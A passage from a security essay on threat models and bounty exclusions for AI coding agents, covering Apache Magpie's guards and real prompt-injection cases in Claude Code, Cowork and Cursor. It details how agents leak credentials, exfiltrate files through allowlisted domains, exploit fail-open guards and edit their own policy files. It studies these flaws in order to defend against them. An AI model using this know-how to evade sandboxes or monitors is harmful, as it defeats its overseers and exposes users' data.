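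Ravia reported the reason for the rejection, but Cursor itself has made a similar argument about a different flaw. The security company Mindgard had found that opening a folder on Windows could run a malicious program planted inside it. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* sets out a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring into their environment, and Cursor gives them controls to manage this. Flaws that depend on malicious content already being there generally fall outside its bounty programme. Cursor added that the practical risk was limited because the attack needed Windows and a folder that already contained the program.

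Listing "MCP server misuse" as a non-goal for a code editor is partly reasonable. A customer who installs a malicious MCP server has run a stranger's program, and the editor can't do much about that. But the term also covers cases involving the official Linear server, a legitimate program that passes along text other people wrote. The customer can realistically prevent only the first kind of misuse.

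The exclusion didn't fit the reported flaws very well either. Ravia says the hostile text could also arrive in a web search result, with no MCP server involved. Ravia also says Cursor built the sandbox partly to make it hard for an attacker to turn a prompt injection into control of the machine. If injection through ordinary content is out of scope, the sandbox loses much of its purpose.

In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, its reply to Cursor, Mindgard accepts shared responsibility in principle but argues that customers can take responsibility for a decision only if the software shows it to them. Developers open unfamiliar repositories every day to inspect them, and this flaw ran code without asking them first. Cursor had pointed to a protective mode called Workspace Trust, but Cursor's documentation confirms Mindgard's two complaints that the mode is off by default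 and that its restricted setting breaks the AI features. The documentation recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories, which is safe but means giving up Cursor for a fairly common task.

Mindgard also separates the scope of a bounty from the security of customers, since a vendor can decline to pay for a report and still have to fix the flaw it describes. Cursor seems to work this way, since in August 2026 it changed the editor so that the planted program no longer runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes another flaw, which Cursor fixed within three days before closing the report as informative.

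According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, its report was also ruled out of scope at first, and HackerOne, the platform that handles such reports, reopened it only after Mindgard objected. When the outcome depends on whether the finder objects, the exclusion is probably too vague. A team can avoid some of this vagueness by writing its threat model first and deriving the bounty rules from it.

### How exclusions compound

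When a threat model excludes a risk, it leaves that risk to someone else, who may exclude it too. Suppose a company sells an application that uses an agent to review code. The application's developers rely on the harness to check permissions, the harness's developers rely on the user to open only safe projects, and the user trusts the application because it comes from a reputable company. A stranger then submits a change whose settings start a program on the user's machine. Nobody checks the settings, because each party has a sensible reason for leaving them to somebody else.

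Part of this chain already exists. *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026), a report from the security company Adversa AI, covers four coding agents, including Claude Code. All four can start MCP servers named in a project's settings as soon as the user agrees to trust the folder. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, reasoning that a user who agrees to trust a folder consents to its whole configuration.

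Anthropic's position is defensible, because someone has to decide whether to trust a project and the harness can't determine who wrote it. Sergey doesn't contest where Anthropic draws the boundary, but complains that users don't know what they are agreeing to. The prompt used to warn that the project could start MCP servers and offer to disable them. The newer prompt only asks whether the user created the project or trusts it.

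In automated runs, there may be no user to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively, with one exception, so the harness relies on consent that nobody gave. Sergey shows that the attack then needs no human action and can work on changes that strangers propose to a repository.

Vendors of similar products tend to exclude similar risks, so they can all leave the same gap. A team can find such gaps by tracing each risk that its non-goals assign to another party until it finds a party that accepts responsibility in its contract or its own threat model. If this leads back to the team, or to a party that has written nothing down, the team still owns the risk.

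The bug-fixing company should do this for its build server. Under Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026, if a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking permission and other software on the machine then runs those files, the user is responsible. A company that used Claude Code as its harness should expect a similar answer about a build server. The maker of the build software will probably expect customers to build only code they trust, and the approving developer sees the branch too late to help, so the risk stays with the company.

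### Whether non-goals are excuses

Critics say that non-goals let vendors dismiss embarrassing flaws, since the company that writes the exclusions usually also judges the reports. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a vendor excluded a flaw on principle or for convenience. VentureBeat lists four disclosures about Anthropic's products in 2026. Anthropic classed one as out of scope, called another expected behaviour, declined a third, TrustFall, and partly patched the fourth. The researchers say that the trust model remains exploitable in all four cases.

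Having no non-goals would be worse, however. OpenClaw's security programme page says that "Nothing is out of scope", as does a stored version of its threat model. Yet its security policy lists exclusions, and another version of the threat model refers readers to that list for the current rules. A researcher who believes the programme page could spend a week on an attack before learning that the policy excludes it.

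A security claim also needs limits before anyone can test it. No experiment could confirm that an agent is "secure", and almost any mishap would refute the claim. David and colleagues make the narrower claim that every effect the monitor lets through complies with the contract, provided that every effect goes through the monitor. A tester who gets the monitor to allow a forbidden request has found a fault in its implementation, while one who bypasses the monitor has shown that the condition does not hold. Zhang's tests recorded no unauthorised effects in 119 cases, which is meaningful evidence because Zhang limits the claim to actions that pass through the runtime.

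Without written exclusions, a team also has no consistent way to sort reports, which AI tools now produce in large numbers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, publish sixteen categories of bug that they don't treat as security issues, with a reason for each. For example, they exclude transfers that never end, because applications already need a way to handle stalled connections.

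In 2026, a developer ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners over curl's code and found that the scanners had read this policy and applied it to their own findings. One scanner discovered that a very long list of form fields could crash the program, and built a 150,000-line configuration file to prove it. It filed the crash as an ordinary bug because the attack only works if the user runs curl with the attacker's settings or arguments. It treated a small memory leak the same way. The developer had fewer irrelevant results to read than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy. This was one person's informal comparison, but the result is plausible because such scanners read a project's documents anyway.

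The reasons for exclusions probably matter more than the categories excluded. curl's maintainers exclude crafted command lines because an attacker who can get someone to run one could just as easily get them to run a command that deletes their files. A reader can apply that reasoning to a new case and see where it fails. Suppose a harness gives its agent no shell but lets it call curl with any options it likes. An injected model can write a crafted curl command but can't run the deletion command, so the reason for the exclusion no longer applies and the harness's builder is responsible for that risk.

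Scanners that follow a policy literally will also follow a bad one, so a careless exclusion could hide real flaws before any person sees them. An agent that can edit the document could also exclude its own sabotage. The bug-fixing company should therefore keep its threat model and policy file outside the repository the agent works on.

The critics are right about exclusions that fail the tests, and a published non-goal at least gives them something specific to criticize. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk, which gives people a small incentive to find unwritten non-goals.

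### The finished threat model for the bug-fixing agent

Once the invented company has made the changes that its trust register suggested, its threat model fits on one page.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | An agent that fixes bugs in one private repository. The head of engineering owns this document. |
| Guarantee: privacy | Source code goes only to the model provider, except for anything in search queries that gets past both checks. |
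| Guarantee: main code | Every change has the approval of a developer who did not assign the work. |
| Guarantee: token | Only the harness can use the repository token, and only to read the code and upload this agent's branches. |
| Guarantee: isolation | Unapproved code runs only in the sandbox or on a disposable build machine. Neither can connect to other company machines, except that the sandbox can read from the package mirror. |
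| Attackers | A mistaken, injected or misaligned model, alone or in coordination with other runs; a developer who misuses the agent. |
| Capabilities | Hostile text takes control with probability 0.07 per input. The model can exploit unpatched kernel flaws and find new flaws in software it can reach. Runs share what they learn over 10,000 tries a year. |
| Trusted components | Everything in the trust register, for the reasons given there. The model is untrusted. |
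| Review | At every change of model, harness or tools, and at least every three months. |

| Kind of non-goal | What the company does not cover | Who owns the risk | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded attacker | People with physical access to the servers, and human administrators of the harness | The IT security team | Any way for the agent to gain an administrator's rights |
| Part owned by someone else | How the model provider stores and protects the code | The provider, under its contract | A breach, or new terms for handling data |
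| Unsupported configuration | Runs without the sandbox, or with automatic merging | The administrator who overrides the settings | The harness starts this way without an override |
| Property never promised | That the model resists injection, or that approved code has no subtle flaws | The approving developer, for code that reaches the main branch | An injected model breaks a guarantee, or reviewers miss more than 20 percent of planted flaws |
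| Risk accepted for cost | Reworded source code in search queries | The head of engineering | A confirmed leak, or a test that extracts a whole file |

Suppose somebody then reports that a web page can make the agent put a joke in a code comment. The company never promised that the model would resist prompt injection, and a developer will see the joke before merging, so the team can close the report. If the same page leads the agent to write code that connects from the build machine to another company server, the isolation guarantee has failed, and it doesn't matter that the attack began as a prompt injection. Suppose someone else shows that the agent sent a reworded function to the search service. The company had accepted that risk, but this is a confirmed leak, so the head of engineering has to decide again whether web search is worth keeping.

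## A complete published example: Apache Magpie's threat model

Nobody has ever sorted a real report with the bug-fixing company's one-page threat model. Apache Magpie (2026) publishes a real and much longer one, which its maintainers have tried out on their own past bugs. Magpie is a free framework that lets people who maintain open-source software hand some of their work to an agent. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Project* (2026) lists its uses as handling security reports, sorting issues and proposed changes, mentoring contributors, and everyday development. The maintainers of Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs, use it to investigate security reports and prepare fixes, according to Apache Magpie's *Still manually triaging security reports?*

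Magpie runs on the maintainer's own computer, inside a harness such as Claude Code. It consists of *skills*, which are written instructions that the harness gives to the model, and *tools*, which are ordinary programs that the agent or the harness runs. One skill imports vulnerability reports from a mailing list into a private tracker, and another drafts the fix as a public code change. The reports come from strangers and may contain prompt injections, and the tracker describes unfixed flaws. A prompt-injected model could therefore have access to secrets and a way to publish them.

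The first version, from May 2026, covered only the security skills. The maintainers extended it to the whole framework in October. On 5 November, they added answers to eleven open questions after checking each answer against the code.

### Roles, boundary and attacker

Apache Magpie assigns a level of trust to everyone and everything that can affect a run. The main entries are:

| Role | Trust |
|---|---|
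| Operator (the maintainer running the harness) | Trusted |
| The project's shared settings | Trusted, because they change only through a reviewed proposal |
| The model | "Semi-trusted executor" |
| Model providers | Trusted with the kinds of data the project has approved for them |
| Authors of reports, emails and comments | Untrusted |

The model is "semi-trusted" because it follows instructions but can make mistakes, and outsiders can steer it. This label doesn't quite match the rest of the document, which treats every command the model writes, and every file it can change inside the sandbox, as untrusted input. In practice, Magpie relies on the model to behave correctly only where no program checks its actions.

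The programs that do the checking form the *enforcement layer*, which runs outside the sandbox. One of them, agent-guard, reads certain shell commands before they run and can refuse them. Another, vetted-ops, offers the agent a fixed list of operations on the project's repository. Two gateways limit which containers the agent can start and which hosts it can contact. For an attacking model, the boundary between the agent and this layer is the most important in the document, because anything the agent writes becomes input to programs with more power than the agent has.

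Many of agent-guard's rules cover ordinary mistakes, such as a comment that accidentally notifies four people or mentions an unannounced vulnerability. When agent-guard refuses a command, it tells the model why and how to correct the command. Apache Magpie points out that an injected instruction and an honest mistake can produce the same command, so the guard treats them identically.

The threat model describes eight attackers, which it calls personas. Persona P6, the *steered agent*, is a model that has read outside content and tries to do what the content says. It might run a command, edit a file, post text or widen its own permissions. P6 can write any command and change any file the sandbox lets it change. It can affect things outside the sandbox only through the enforcement layer or with the operator's approval. The other personas include a malicious reporter, a careless insider, and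 a hostile repository that the operator has opened but not adopted.

P6 is a prompt-injected model, and none of the eight personas is a misaligned model. The checks on P6's commands would also apply to a misaligned model, but a team that planned its tests from the personas alone would have no reason to look for misalignment.

Magpie's threat model also excludes a malicious operator, someone who can already run code under the operator's account outside the agent, a malicious harness or model provider, and anyone who can break the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic.

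### The parts of a claim

The document makes 36 claims about what Magpie guarantees. Each has the same parts, as in this one about adapters, the tools that connect Magpie to outside services:

| Part | Entry for claim C-K3 |
|---|---|
| Property | Adapters send credentials only over verified encrypted connections, and do not pass them on when a server redirects the request to another site |
| Conditions | Applies to eight named tools, when they connect to another computer |
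| Symptom of violation | Information leak: a credential travels unencrypted or reaches another site |
| Severity | Critical |
| Provenance | Documented for the tools whose own documentation states it; confirmed by a maintainer as the target for all adapters |

The symptom is what a researcher has to demonstrate. The maintainers choose it from six types: a crash, an information leak, wrong output, an unapproved action, a bypassed check, or code that runs where it shouldn't. Severity ranges from low to critical, which covers harms such as stolen credentials or code escaping the sandbox.

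A *provenance tag* records where a statement came from. "Documented" means that a maintainer wrote it in a file in the repository, and the tag cites that file. "Maintainer", with a date, means that a member of the project's management committee confirmed it on the record. "Assumption" means that it is a cautious default that nobody has confirmed. "Inferred" means that it comes from reading the code or from noticing that a feature is missing. In the November version, 27 claims are documented and nine have a maintainer's confirmation.

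Nobody may use an inferred claim to close a report, because code shows what a program does, including its bugs, but not what its makers promised. Suppose a tool saves a password in a file that every user of the computer can read. Someone inferring the rules from the code might write that the tool doesn't protect its files, and a colleague could later cite that line to reject a report about the password.

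The rule matters more when a model drafts the document, because without the tags the model's guess could pass for the project's own position. Magpie includes skills that prepare and update threat models. Under the "strict" policy that Magpie's maintainers chose, assumptions can't justify closing a report either. Both kinds of statement can only justify referring it to a person.

### Disclaimers and false friends

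Seventeen disclaimers describe what Magpie doesn't provide. Many also name a *false friend*, a feature that looks like a protection but either isn't one or protects against something else.

| False friend | What a user might assume | What Apache Magpie disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that tells the model never to do something | The agent can't do it | The model may not follow the skill |
| Patterns that block shell commands such as `curl` | The agent can't send data that way | The patterns are advisory |
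| agent-guard | It contains the agent | It ignores most commands, including one that reads the operator's private keys |
| The egress gateway | It stops leaks | It filters by host, and an approved host such as github.com can carry data out |
| The program that checks sandbox settings | The operator's own settings are safe | It checks only the settings that Magpie ships |

A user might mistake a pattern that blocks commands beginning with `curl` for a rule against sending data, but an agent can make the same request from a Python script. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* says the real control is the allowlist of network hosts. A program can still get around the allowlist by sending encrypted DNS lookups through an approved network provider, and the maintainers keep the `curl` patterns partly to cover this gap.

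Conventional software has false friends too. The threat model for Apache Groovy, a programming language, follows a similar scheme and lists as a false friend a feature that interrupts scripts after a set time. The feature stops runaway scripts, but a malicious script can get past it.

### The order of the rules

A *triager*, the person who sorts incoming reports, applies nine rules in order and stops at the first match:

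1. The report matches an entry in the list of known non-findings, which is currently empty.
2. It concerns a component that Magpie doesn't support.
3. It needs an unsupported configuration, such as running without confirmation prompts.
4. The fault lies in a dependency that Magpie used as documented.
5. The attacker has to control an input that Magpie trusts.
6. The attacker needs an excluded capability.
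7. The report concerns a property that Magpie disclaims.
8. The report shows a violation of a claim.
9. Nothing above applies.

A match with any of the first seven rules closes the report if the statement behind the rule is documented or a maintainer has confirmed it. The report is valid if a claim is violated. If nothing applies, the result is "MODEL-GAP", which means the threat model doesn't settle the case. A person then has to decide it, and the maintainers have to revise the document. Apache Groovy has the same category and tells automated scanners to use it for ambiguous findings instead of silently dropping them.

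### Three reports

The document's worked example is a report that the GitLab adapter follows a redirect to another host and sends its access token there, where a network attacker collects it. Magpie supports this adapter, and the fault needs no unusual configuration. Server responses are untrusted, and the document includes a network attacker among its personas. No disclaimer covers the case. Claim C-K3 names the GitLab adapter and forbids exactly this behavior, so the report is valid and critical. The example resembles a real bug that the project fixed.

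The adapter would violate the claim whether the redirect was forged or genuine. A sceptical triager might rule out a forged redirect because the attacker would have to break encryption, which is an excluded capability. But the genuine server could send a redirect to an unencrypted address, and anyone on the network could then read the token.

Suppose another researcher reports that a hostile comment led the agent to run a command to print the operator's private key. agent-guard let the command run, but the sandbox blocked access to the key file. The guard is a supported component, and the operator was using the recommended settings. No dependency failed, since the sandbox worked. The author of the comment is untrusted and a steered agent can write any command, so neither the rule on trusted inputs nor the one on excluded capabilities applies. The disclaimer about agent-guard does apply, because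 it states that the guard does not cover such commands. The triager closes the report as by design.

If a mistake in Magpie's settings had let the agent read the key, the triager would be wrong to close the report. Magpie claims that an agent under the recommended settings can't read credential files, and it rates a violation as critical. But the triager reaches the disclaimers before the claims, and the disclaimer would still seem to apply. A triager therefore has to compare a disclaimer with the harm the report describes as well as the component it names.

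In Magpie's adversarial review, models from other companies criticise a code change before the operator publishes it. If one of these reviewers opens a file outside the folder it was given, no rule in the threat model settles how to classify a report of it. The review tool is a supported component, and its documentation says that some reviewers can do this, so no dependency has broken its contract. The reviewer doesn't have to be malicious, so the report doesn't depend on an attacker that the threat model excludes. One disclaimer covers what a reviewer reads inside its folder, but this file was outside it. One claim limits what Magpie puts in the reviewer's prompt, but the reviewer found the file without help from the prompt.

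The result is MODEL-GAP. The maintainers list this as an open question and have to choose between confining the reviewers and adding a disclaimer. The redirect bug would also be classified as MODEL-GAP if it occurred in an adapter that C-K3 doesn't name, such as the one for Forgejo, another code-hosting service.

### Testing the rules on past bugs

Before publishing the full document, the maintainers ran a *backtest*, sorting about 40 past items with the draft rules to see whether the results made sense. They used issues, proposed changes and code scanner alerts because Magpie had no published security advisories. Apache Magpie describes the sorting as blind, which presumably means the sorter didn't look at what the project had done about each item.

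Three statements in the draft would have closed reports of bugs that the project had fixed:

- The draft listed the tools for developing Magpie as unsupported. One of them, a program that tests skills, had followed links to files outside the sandbox.
- A disclaimer said that deny rules were only advisory. This is true of the patterns for shell commands, but the draft also covered the harness's own file tools, whose deny rules are meant to work. The project had fixed some that didn't.
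- A disclaimer about vetted-ops was broad enough to cover its policy file. The agent had been able to edit that file and so change its own limits.

The maintainers narrowed all three. A review then found two more statements that were too broad, one of which could have been used to dismiss a containment failure as a dependency's fault. The backtest also revealed gaps that led to five new claims, one of them based on an incident in which an outsider's text crashed a dashboard.

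After the changes, none of the fixed bugs led to a closed report. But the maintainers had adjusted the rules to fit those same bugs, so the next 40 reports will be a fairer test of the revised version. The earlier result of three wrong closures in about 40 items, or roughly one in 13, is a better estimate of how a careful first draft performs. A backtest also can't reveal an attack that nobody has reported.

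The test still takes little effort, and any team with a bug tracker can copy it. The overly broad disclaimers probably looked sensible when they were written, and the problem was noticed only when they were applied to real cases.

Magpie's maintainers also use past bugs to protect the document from tampering. A reporter whose finding they rejected could plant a comment in the tracker claiming that the team had agreed to treat that kind of flaw as a non-finding. This injection could cause the skill that updates the threat model to add an exclusion to the list that triagers check before anything else, which would hide the next attack.

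To prevent this, a new entry has to cite an existing statement in the threat model, and someone's claim that the team agreed doesn't count. Every proposed change also has to go through the backtest again. If the change would close a report of a fixed bug, the proposer has to narrow it. But both safeguards are instructions in the updating skill, so the model applies them to its own proposal. Having a person read the change before approving it is a stronger protection, but Magpie doesn't currently require a second person to approve changes to its main code.

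### When to revise the document

Apache Magpie lists the events that require a revision:

- A new family of skills, tool adapter, enforcement component or installation method ships.
- A component changes what it trusts or what it runs outside the sandbox.
- The shipped settings change, or the list of models approved for private data does.
- A report ends in MODEL-GAP.
- Somebody closes a report on the strength of an inferred or assumed statement.
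- The quarterly red-team exercise or an audit before a release takes place.

Most of these are events that somebody will notice, so they are more dependable than a promise to review the document regularly. The quarterly exercise is the least dependable because nobody has scheduled it, according to a list of accepted gaps carried over from the May version.

The list of revision triggers doesn't include a switch to a more capable model. Approving a new model for private data triggers a revision, but a provider can replace the model behind a familiar name without anyone editing the list of approved models. P6 can already write any command, so its description wouldn't change. But the new model might find a way through the sandbox that the old one couldn't, and most of the strongest claims depend on the sandbox.

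### Where the claims are weakest

Some of Magpie's claims depend on the model obeying its instructions. Projects can customise a skill, and Magpie claims that no customisation can weaken its safety rules, but it acknowledges that the model, not a program, decides whether a customisation does so. Similarly, when a project pins Magpie to a version, the agent is supposed to check that the version label still points to the same code. A prompt-injected agent could falsely report that it does.

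These claims also conflict with the disclaimer that the model may not follow a skill. If someone reported that a customisation had weakened a safety rule, a strict triager could close the report, because disclaimers come before claims and Magpie never guaranteed that the model would obey. No report could then count as a violation of the claim. The maintainers corrected similar overlaps after the backtest, so they would probably correct this one too. They could move the checks into code or withdraw the claims.

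agent-guard has a different weakness: it *fails open*, meaning that if the guard itself hits an error, the command runs anyway. This is defensible for a program that mostly prevents stray notifications, since a bug in it would otherwise stop all work. It is much harder to defend against a hostile model, which writes the text that the guard has to interpret and could look for a command that makes it fail. Six items in the backtest involved commands that the guard had misread or failed to recognise.

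The agent can also switch off one of the guard's rules by adding an override to its command. Magpie's threat model claims only that the override will be visible in the transcript, and says this is no control against a steered agent. So although hostile text can't influence the guard directly, it can get the model to switch off the rule. By contrast, vetted-ops and the program that protects private mail block the action when they hit an error.

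The harness provides the sandbox, which has to stop what the guard misses. Magpie configures the sandbox but treats defects in it as the harness vendor's responsibility. This is fair for a volunteer project, though a maintainer who relies on the sandbox should check that the vendor accepts reports of such defects. Trusting the model provider is also reasonable, at least with data. But a provider acting in good faith can still supply a misaligned model, and the document doesn't cover how to treat one.

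Most of the claims also assume the recommended sandbox, permissions and clean environment. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) describes this setup as opt-in. Magpie requires it for the security skills but only recommends it for the others, even though without it the agent can read and write whatever the operator's account can. Magpie also doesn't detect when an operator has turned off the confirmation prompts. An operator could work for months in an unsupported configuration and find out only when a triager closes their report.

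Even in the supported configuration, the last defence is the operator, who has to read each proposed change. The maintainers concede that an operator who approves drafts without reading them has in effect created an autonomous system, which they exclude from the threat model. Some operators will probably approve drafts unread, given how quickly Claude Code's users tired of approving requests.

### Whether to publish

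Magpie's maintainers have publicly documented most of its weaknesses. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that more producers should publish their threat models. A customer can then see which threats the designers anticipated, compare them with its own needs and add any missing protection. Without the threat model, the customer has to reconstruct the designers' reasoning or trust their claim that the product is secure. The Apache Software Foundation encourages its projects to publish a security model for similar reasons, and adds that doing so helps them judge security reports.

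Automated scanners also read threat models. According to *not a security issue* (2026), the developer who found that scanners had applied curl's published exclusions also collected about 500 repositories that contain a threat model. The files' names vary, and some are several folders deep, so a scanner has to search for them.

Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the usual objection that a published threat model gives attackers a roadmap, because it describes how a product is secured, not how to break it. A team that feels unsafe publishing one probably has a real flaw to fix. Secrecy also gives limited protection against a determined opponent. Iran presumably tried to keep the workings of its Natanz nuclear facility secret, and the Stuxnet malware reached it anyway. They concede that publication makes missing or inadequate defences easier to find.

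They also cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which from late 2027 will require many products' technical documentation to include a cybersecurity risk assessment, and say this amounts to requiring publication. That is an overstatement, because manufacturers must keep the documentation available for regulators but don't have to publish all of it. Still, the requirement means many companies will soon have most of the material ready.

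Kohnfelder and Shostack had human attackers in mind, but an attacking model may be working in the repository that contains the document. From Magpie's threat model, it could learn which commands agent-guard inspects, that the guard fails open, what the overrides are called, and that data can leave through an approved host. It could also learn that edit restrictions don't fully protect a policy file kept inside the repository. A model that has only a few steps before somebody notices would save time by reading all this in one place. A published file may also enter the training data of later models, which would then have this information from the start.

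Publishing the threat model probably adds little risk for Magpie. Its source code is public, so a capable model could discover the same facts, and an outsider could put them in an injection. Publishing also lets other people find the gaps and push for fixes. The risk is greater for a company with private code, since its agent might otherwise know little about the checks outside its sandbox.

Such a company can publish part of its threat model and keep the rest secret. Kohnfelder and Shostack mention that banknote printers keep secret some of the marks that reveal forgeries, although everyone knows such marks exist. The bug-fixing company could likewise publish its guarantees, the attackers it considers and its non-goals, and say that it tests its reviewers with planted flaws. It should keep secret the flaws, any marker strings and the exact conditions that set off an alarm. These only work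 if the model doesn't recognise them, whereas a sandbox should hold even against a model that has read its full description.

### How open-source projects work now

Few projects have anything like Magpie's document. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*, interviewed 25 open-source developers about how they look for threats. Almost all (22 to 24, by the paper's definition) looked for them ad hoc. Some kept possible attacks in mind as they wrote code, and others relied on threats they already knew. Only a few used a structured method such as STRIDE. The researchers mostly recruited from projects where security matters, so open-source developers in general probably do less threat modeling.

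The results are rarely public. About half of the developers discussed threats mainly in issue trackers, where no one can see all the threats together, and one kept the documentation "only on my hard drive". Several worried that a written threat model would go out of date as the code changed, or that the extra work would drive volunteers away.

The study gives no clear evidence that structured methods lead to fewer vulnerabilities. Kaur and colleagues counted known vulnerabilities in 32 of the participants' projects. The three with more structured methods had 0, 2 and 95. Most of the ad hoc projects had none or one, though some had more than 30. The researchers acknowledge that the projects differed too much in size and purpose for these counts to show whether structured methods help. Kohnfelder and Shostack cite examples and experience in favour of publishing threat models, but they give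 no measurements.

A volunteer project is therefore unlikely to maintain 36 claims with provenance tags, and it may not need to. One developer in the study worked on a large project whose security team had done the structured analysis and turned it into a checklist for everyone else. A few others had inherited a threat model by starting from a copy of a project that had one. The Apache Software Foundation also accepts very short threat models. The one for Apache Commons, a collection of code libraries, just tells users not to give the libraries input that might be malicious unless their documentation allows it.

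A project that adopts Magpie can inherit much of its threat model in the same way, but it still has to describe its own system. The foundation advises anyone who deploys software to write a wider threat model that uses the components' threat models as inputs. A project that uses Magpie would therefore record whether every maintainer has turned on the recommended sandbox and who reads the agent's proposals before they go out.

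## Prompt-injected agents in real products: which assumptions failed

Magpie's maintainers found their overly broad disclaimers by replaying old bugs. Companies with widely used products more often learn that an assumption is bad when somebody breaks it. In May 2026, Anthropic described four such cases from Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and in July Pillar Security published seven findings about other companies' coding agents.

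### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Claude Code's designers assumed that nothing in a project folder could take effect before the user answered a prompt about whether to trust the folder. But the program read the project's settings before the user answered, and those settings can define *hooks*, commands that run automatically at set moments. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had consented to anything. A developer who downloaded a stranger's repository to review a proposed change could run the stranger's command just by starting Claude Code.

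In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they reported to Anthropic in the same period. One let a project approve its own MCP servers, so the servers' start-up commands ran before the user could read the question. Another let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server, which received the user's API key, the password-like string that identifies a customer to Anthropic. That key could give access to files shared by the user's team. Anthropic fixed the MCP flaw in 19 days and the key leak in 61.

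The other flaw the researchers found took effect after the user had answered the prompt. The prompt said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected to be asked again before any hook ran, but the hook ran as soon as they clicked yes. Anthropic responded with a more explicit warning. Asking first is therefore not enough if users don't know what they are agreeing to, which was also Sergey's complaint about the later version of the prompt.

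Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it interprets project settings or contacts Anthropic's servers. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. The corrected line in the threat model would be:

- Everything in a project folder is untrusted input. Until the user agrees to trust the folder, the harness does not interpret its settings, run its commands or send network requests. The prompt names every command that a yes will start.

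### A hostile request from a legitimate user

Anthropic's model-level defences against injection rely on the user's intent and assume that the user's typed requests express it. In the phishing exercise, the employee had pasted in a stranger's prompt, and Claude sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the user supplies the instruction, and Anthropic concedes that these defences could not have helped.

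A model that recognised every hostile web page and email would still have complied, because the instruction came from the person it is supposed to obey. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. Many probably would have, but Anthropic didn't test any, and some might have asked why a routine setup needed to send passwords to an unfamiliar address.

A developer could train the model to refuse such requests no matter who makes them, but it would still comply some of the time. It would also refuse some legitimate work, since deploying software often involves reading credentials and sending them to a cloud service.

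Anthropic concludes that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped the theft. Egress controls can block the transmission whatever its purpose, and file restrictions can keep the agent from accessing the credentials. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, these limits must hold even when a request appears authorised.

Such limits are harder to set when the agent needs credentials to do its job. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a separate token with narrower rights for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's credentials. An attacker who gets the token can still misuse it, but with fewer rights and for less time.

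- A request that a user types may come from an attacker. Whoever asks, the agent cannot read the user's stored credentials or send data to an unapproved address.

### An approved domain with too many functions

Restricting an agent's outgoing traffic to approved addresses protects data only if all of those addresses are safe. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it, and the designers assumed that traffic to this address was safe. Outside researchers then showed that a hostile file in the user's folder, containing the attacker's API key, could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

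Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of destinations. It now describes each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain lets the agent use every function it can reach there. In this case, those functions included uploading files to anyone's account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes a request to the API only if the request carries the token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks request headers that would let the agent make Anthropic's servers fetch content for it. It has to run inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

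Anthropic lists this flaw among the risks it missed, but others had already reported it. Willison (2026) identifies it as one he had already covered. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* had demonstrated the attack two days after Cowork's release and attributed it to "known-but-unresolved isolation flaws". According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), researchers had found the vulnerability in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files.

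In effect, Anthropic had made preventing the leak a non-goal and assigned the risk to the user. This might have been tolerable for a programmers' tool, but it fits badly with a product that office workers use on their own documents. Anthropic should have reconsidered that decision when it released Cowork.

Anthropic also says that, as with the phished employee, the model layer had nothing unusual to catch. That is less convincing here because the instructions were hidden in a file. Anthropic recommends scanning tool results before the model reads them, and a similar scan of the file might have found the instructions, though nobody should rely on such a scan.

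An allowlist also restricts only the traffic that passes through it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch features bypass the egress controls entirely, which is documented but easy to miss.

- For each approved domain, the threat model lists every function the agent can reach there and whose account each function can act on. It also lists every feature that reaches the network by another route.

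### Isolation that hid the agent

Business customers assumed their security software would show what Claude Cowork was doing, but Cowork ran in a virtual machine, which the software listed as a single process and couldn't monitor from the inside.

The event logs that Anthropic now provides are a weak substitute, because they would record a leak through an approved domain as an authorised call. Anthropic advises other builders to plan early for this discussion with customers.

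- The customer's monitoring software cannot see inside the virtual machine. A named team reviews the exported logs at stated intervals, and nobody watches the agent live.

Anthropic later moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host computer, partly because administrators can audit them more easily there. As a result, the virtual machine no longer limits what the servers can do when the agent calls them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports that researchers showed how Cowork could break out of the virtual machine and access files on a Mac, a problem that Anthropic only partly mitigated.

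### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

Pillar's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) tested the coding agents Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Its findings concern programs outside the sandbox that trust what the agent produces. The usual sandbox lets an agent write inside the project folder and protects everything outside it. This design assumes that a file in the folder does nothing until someone chooses to run it.

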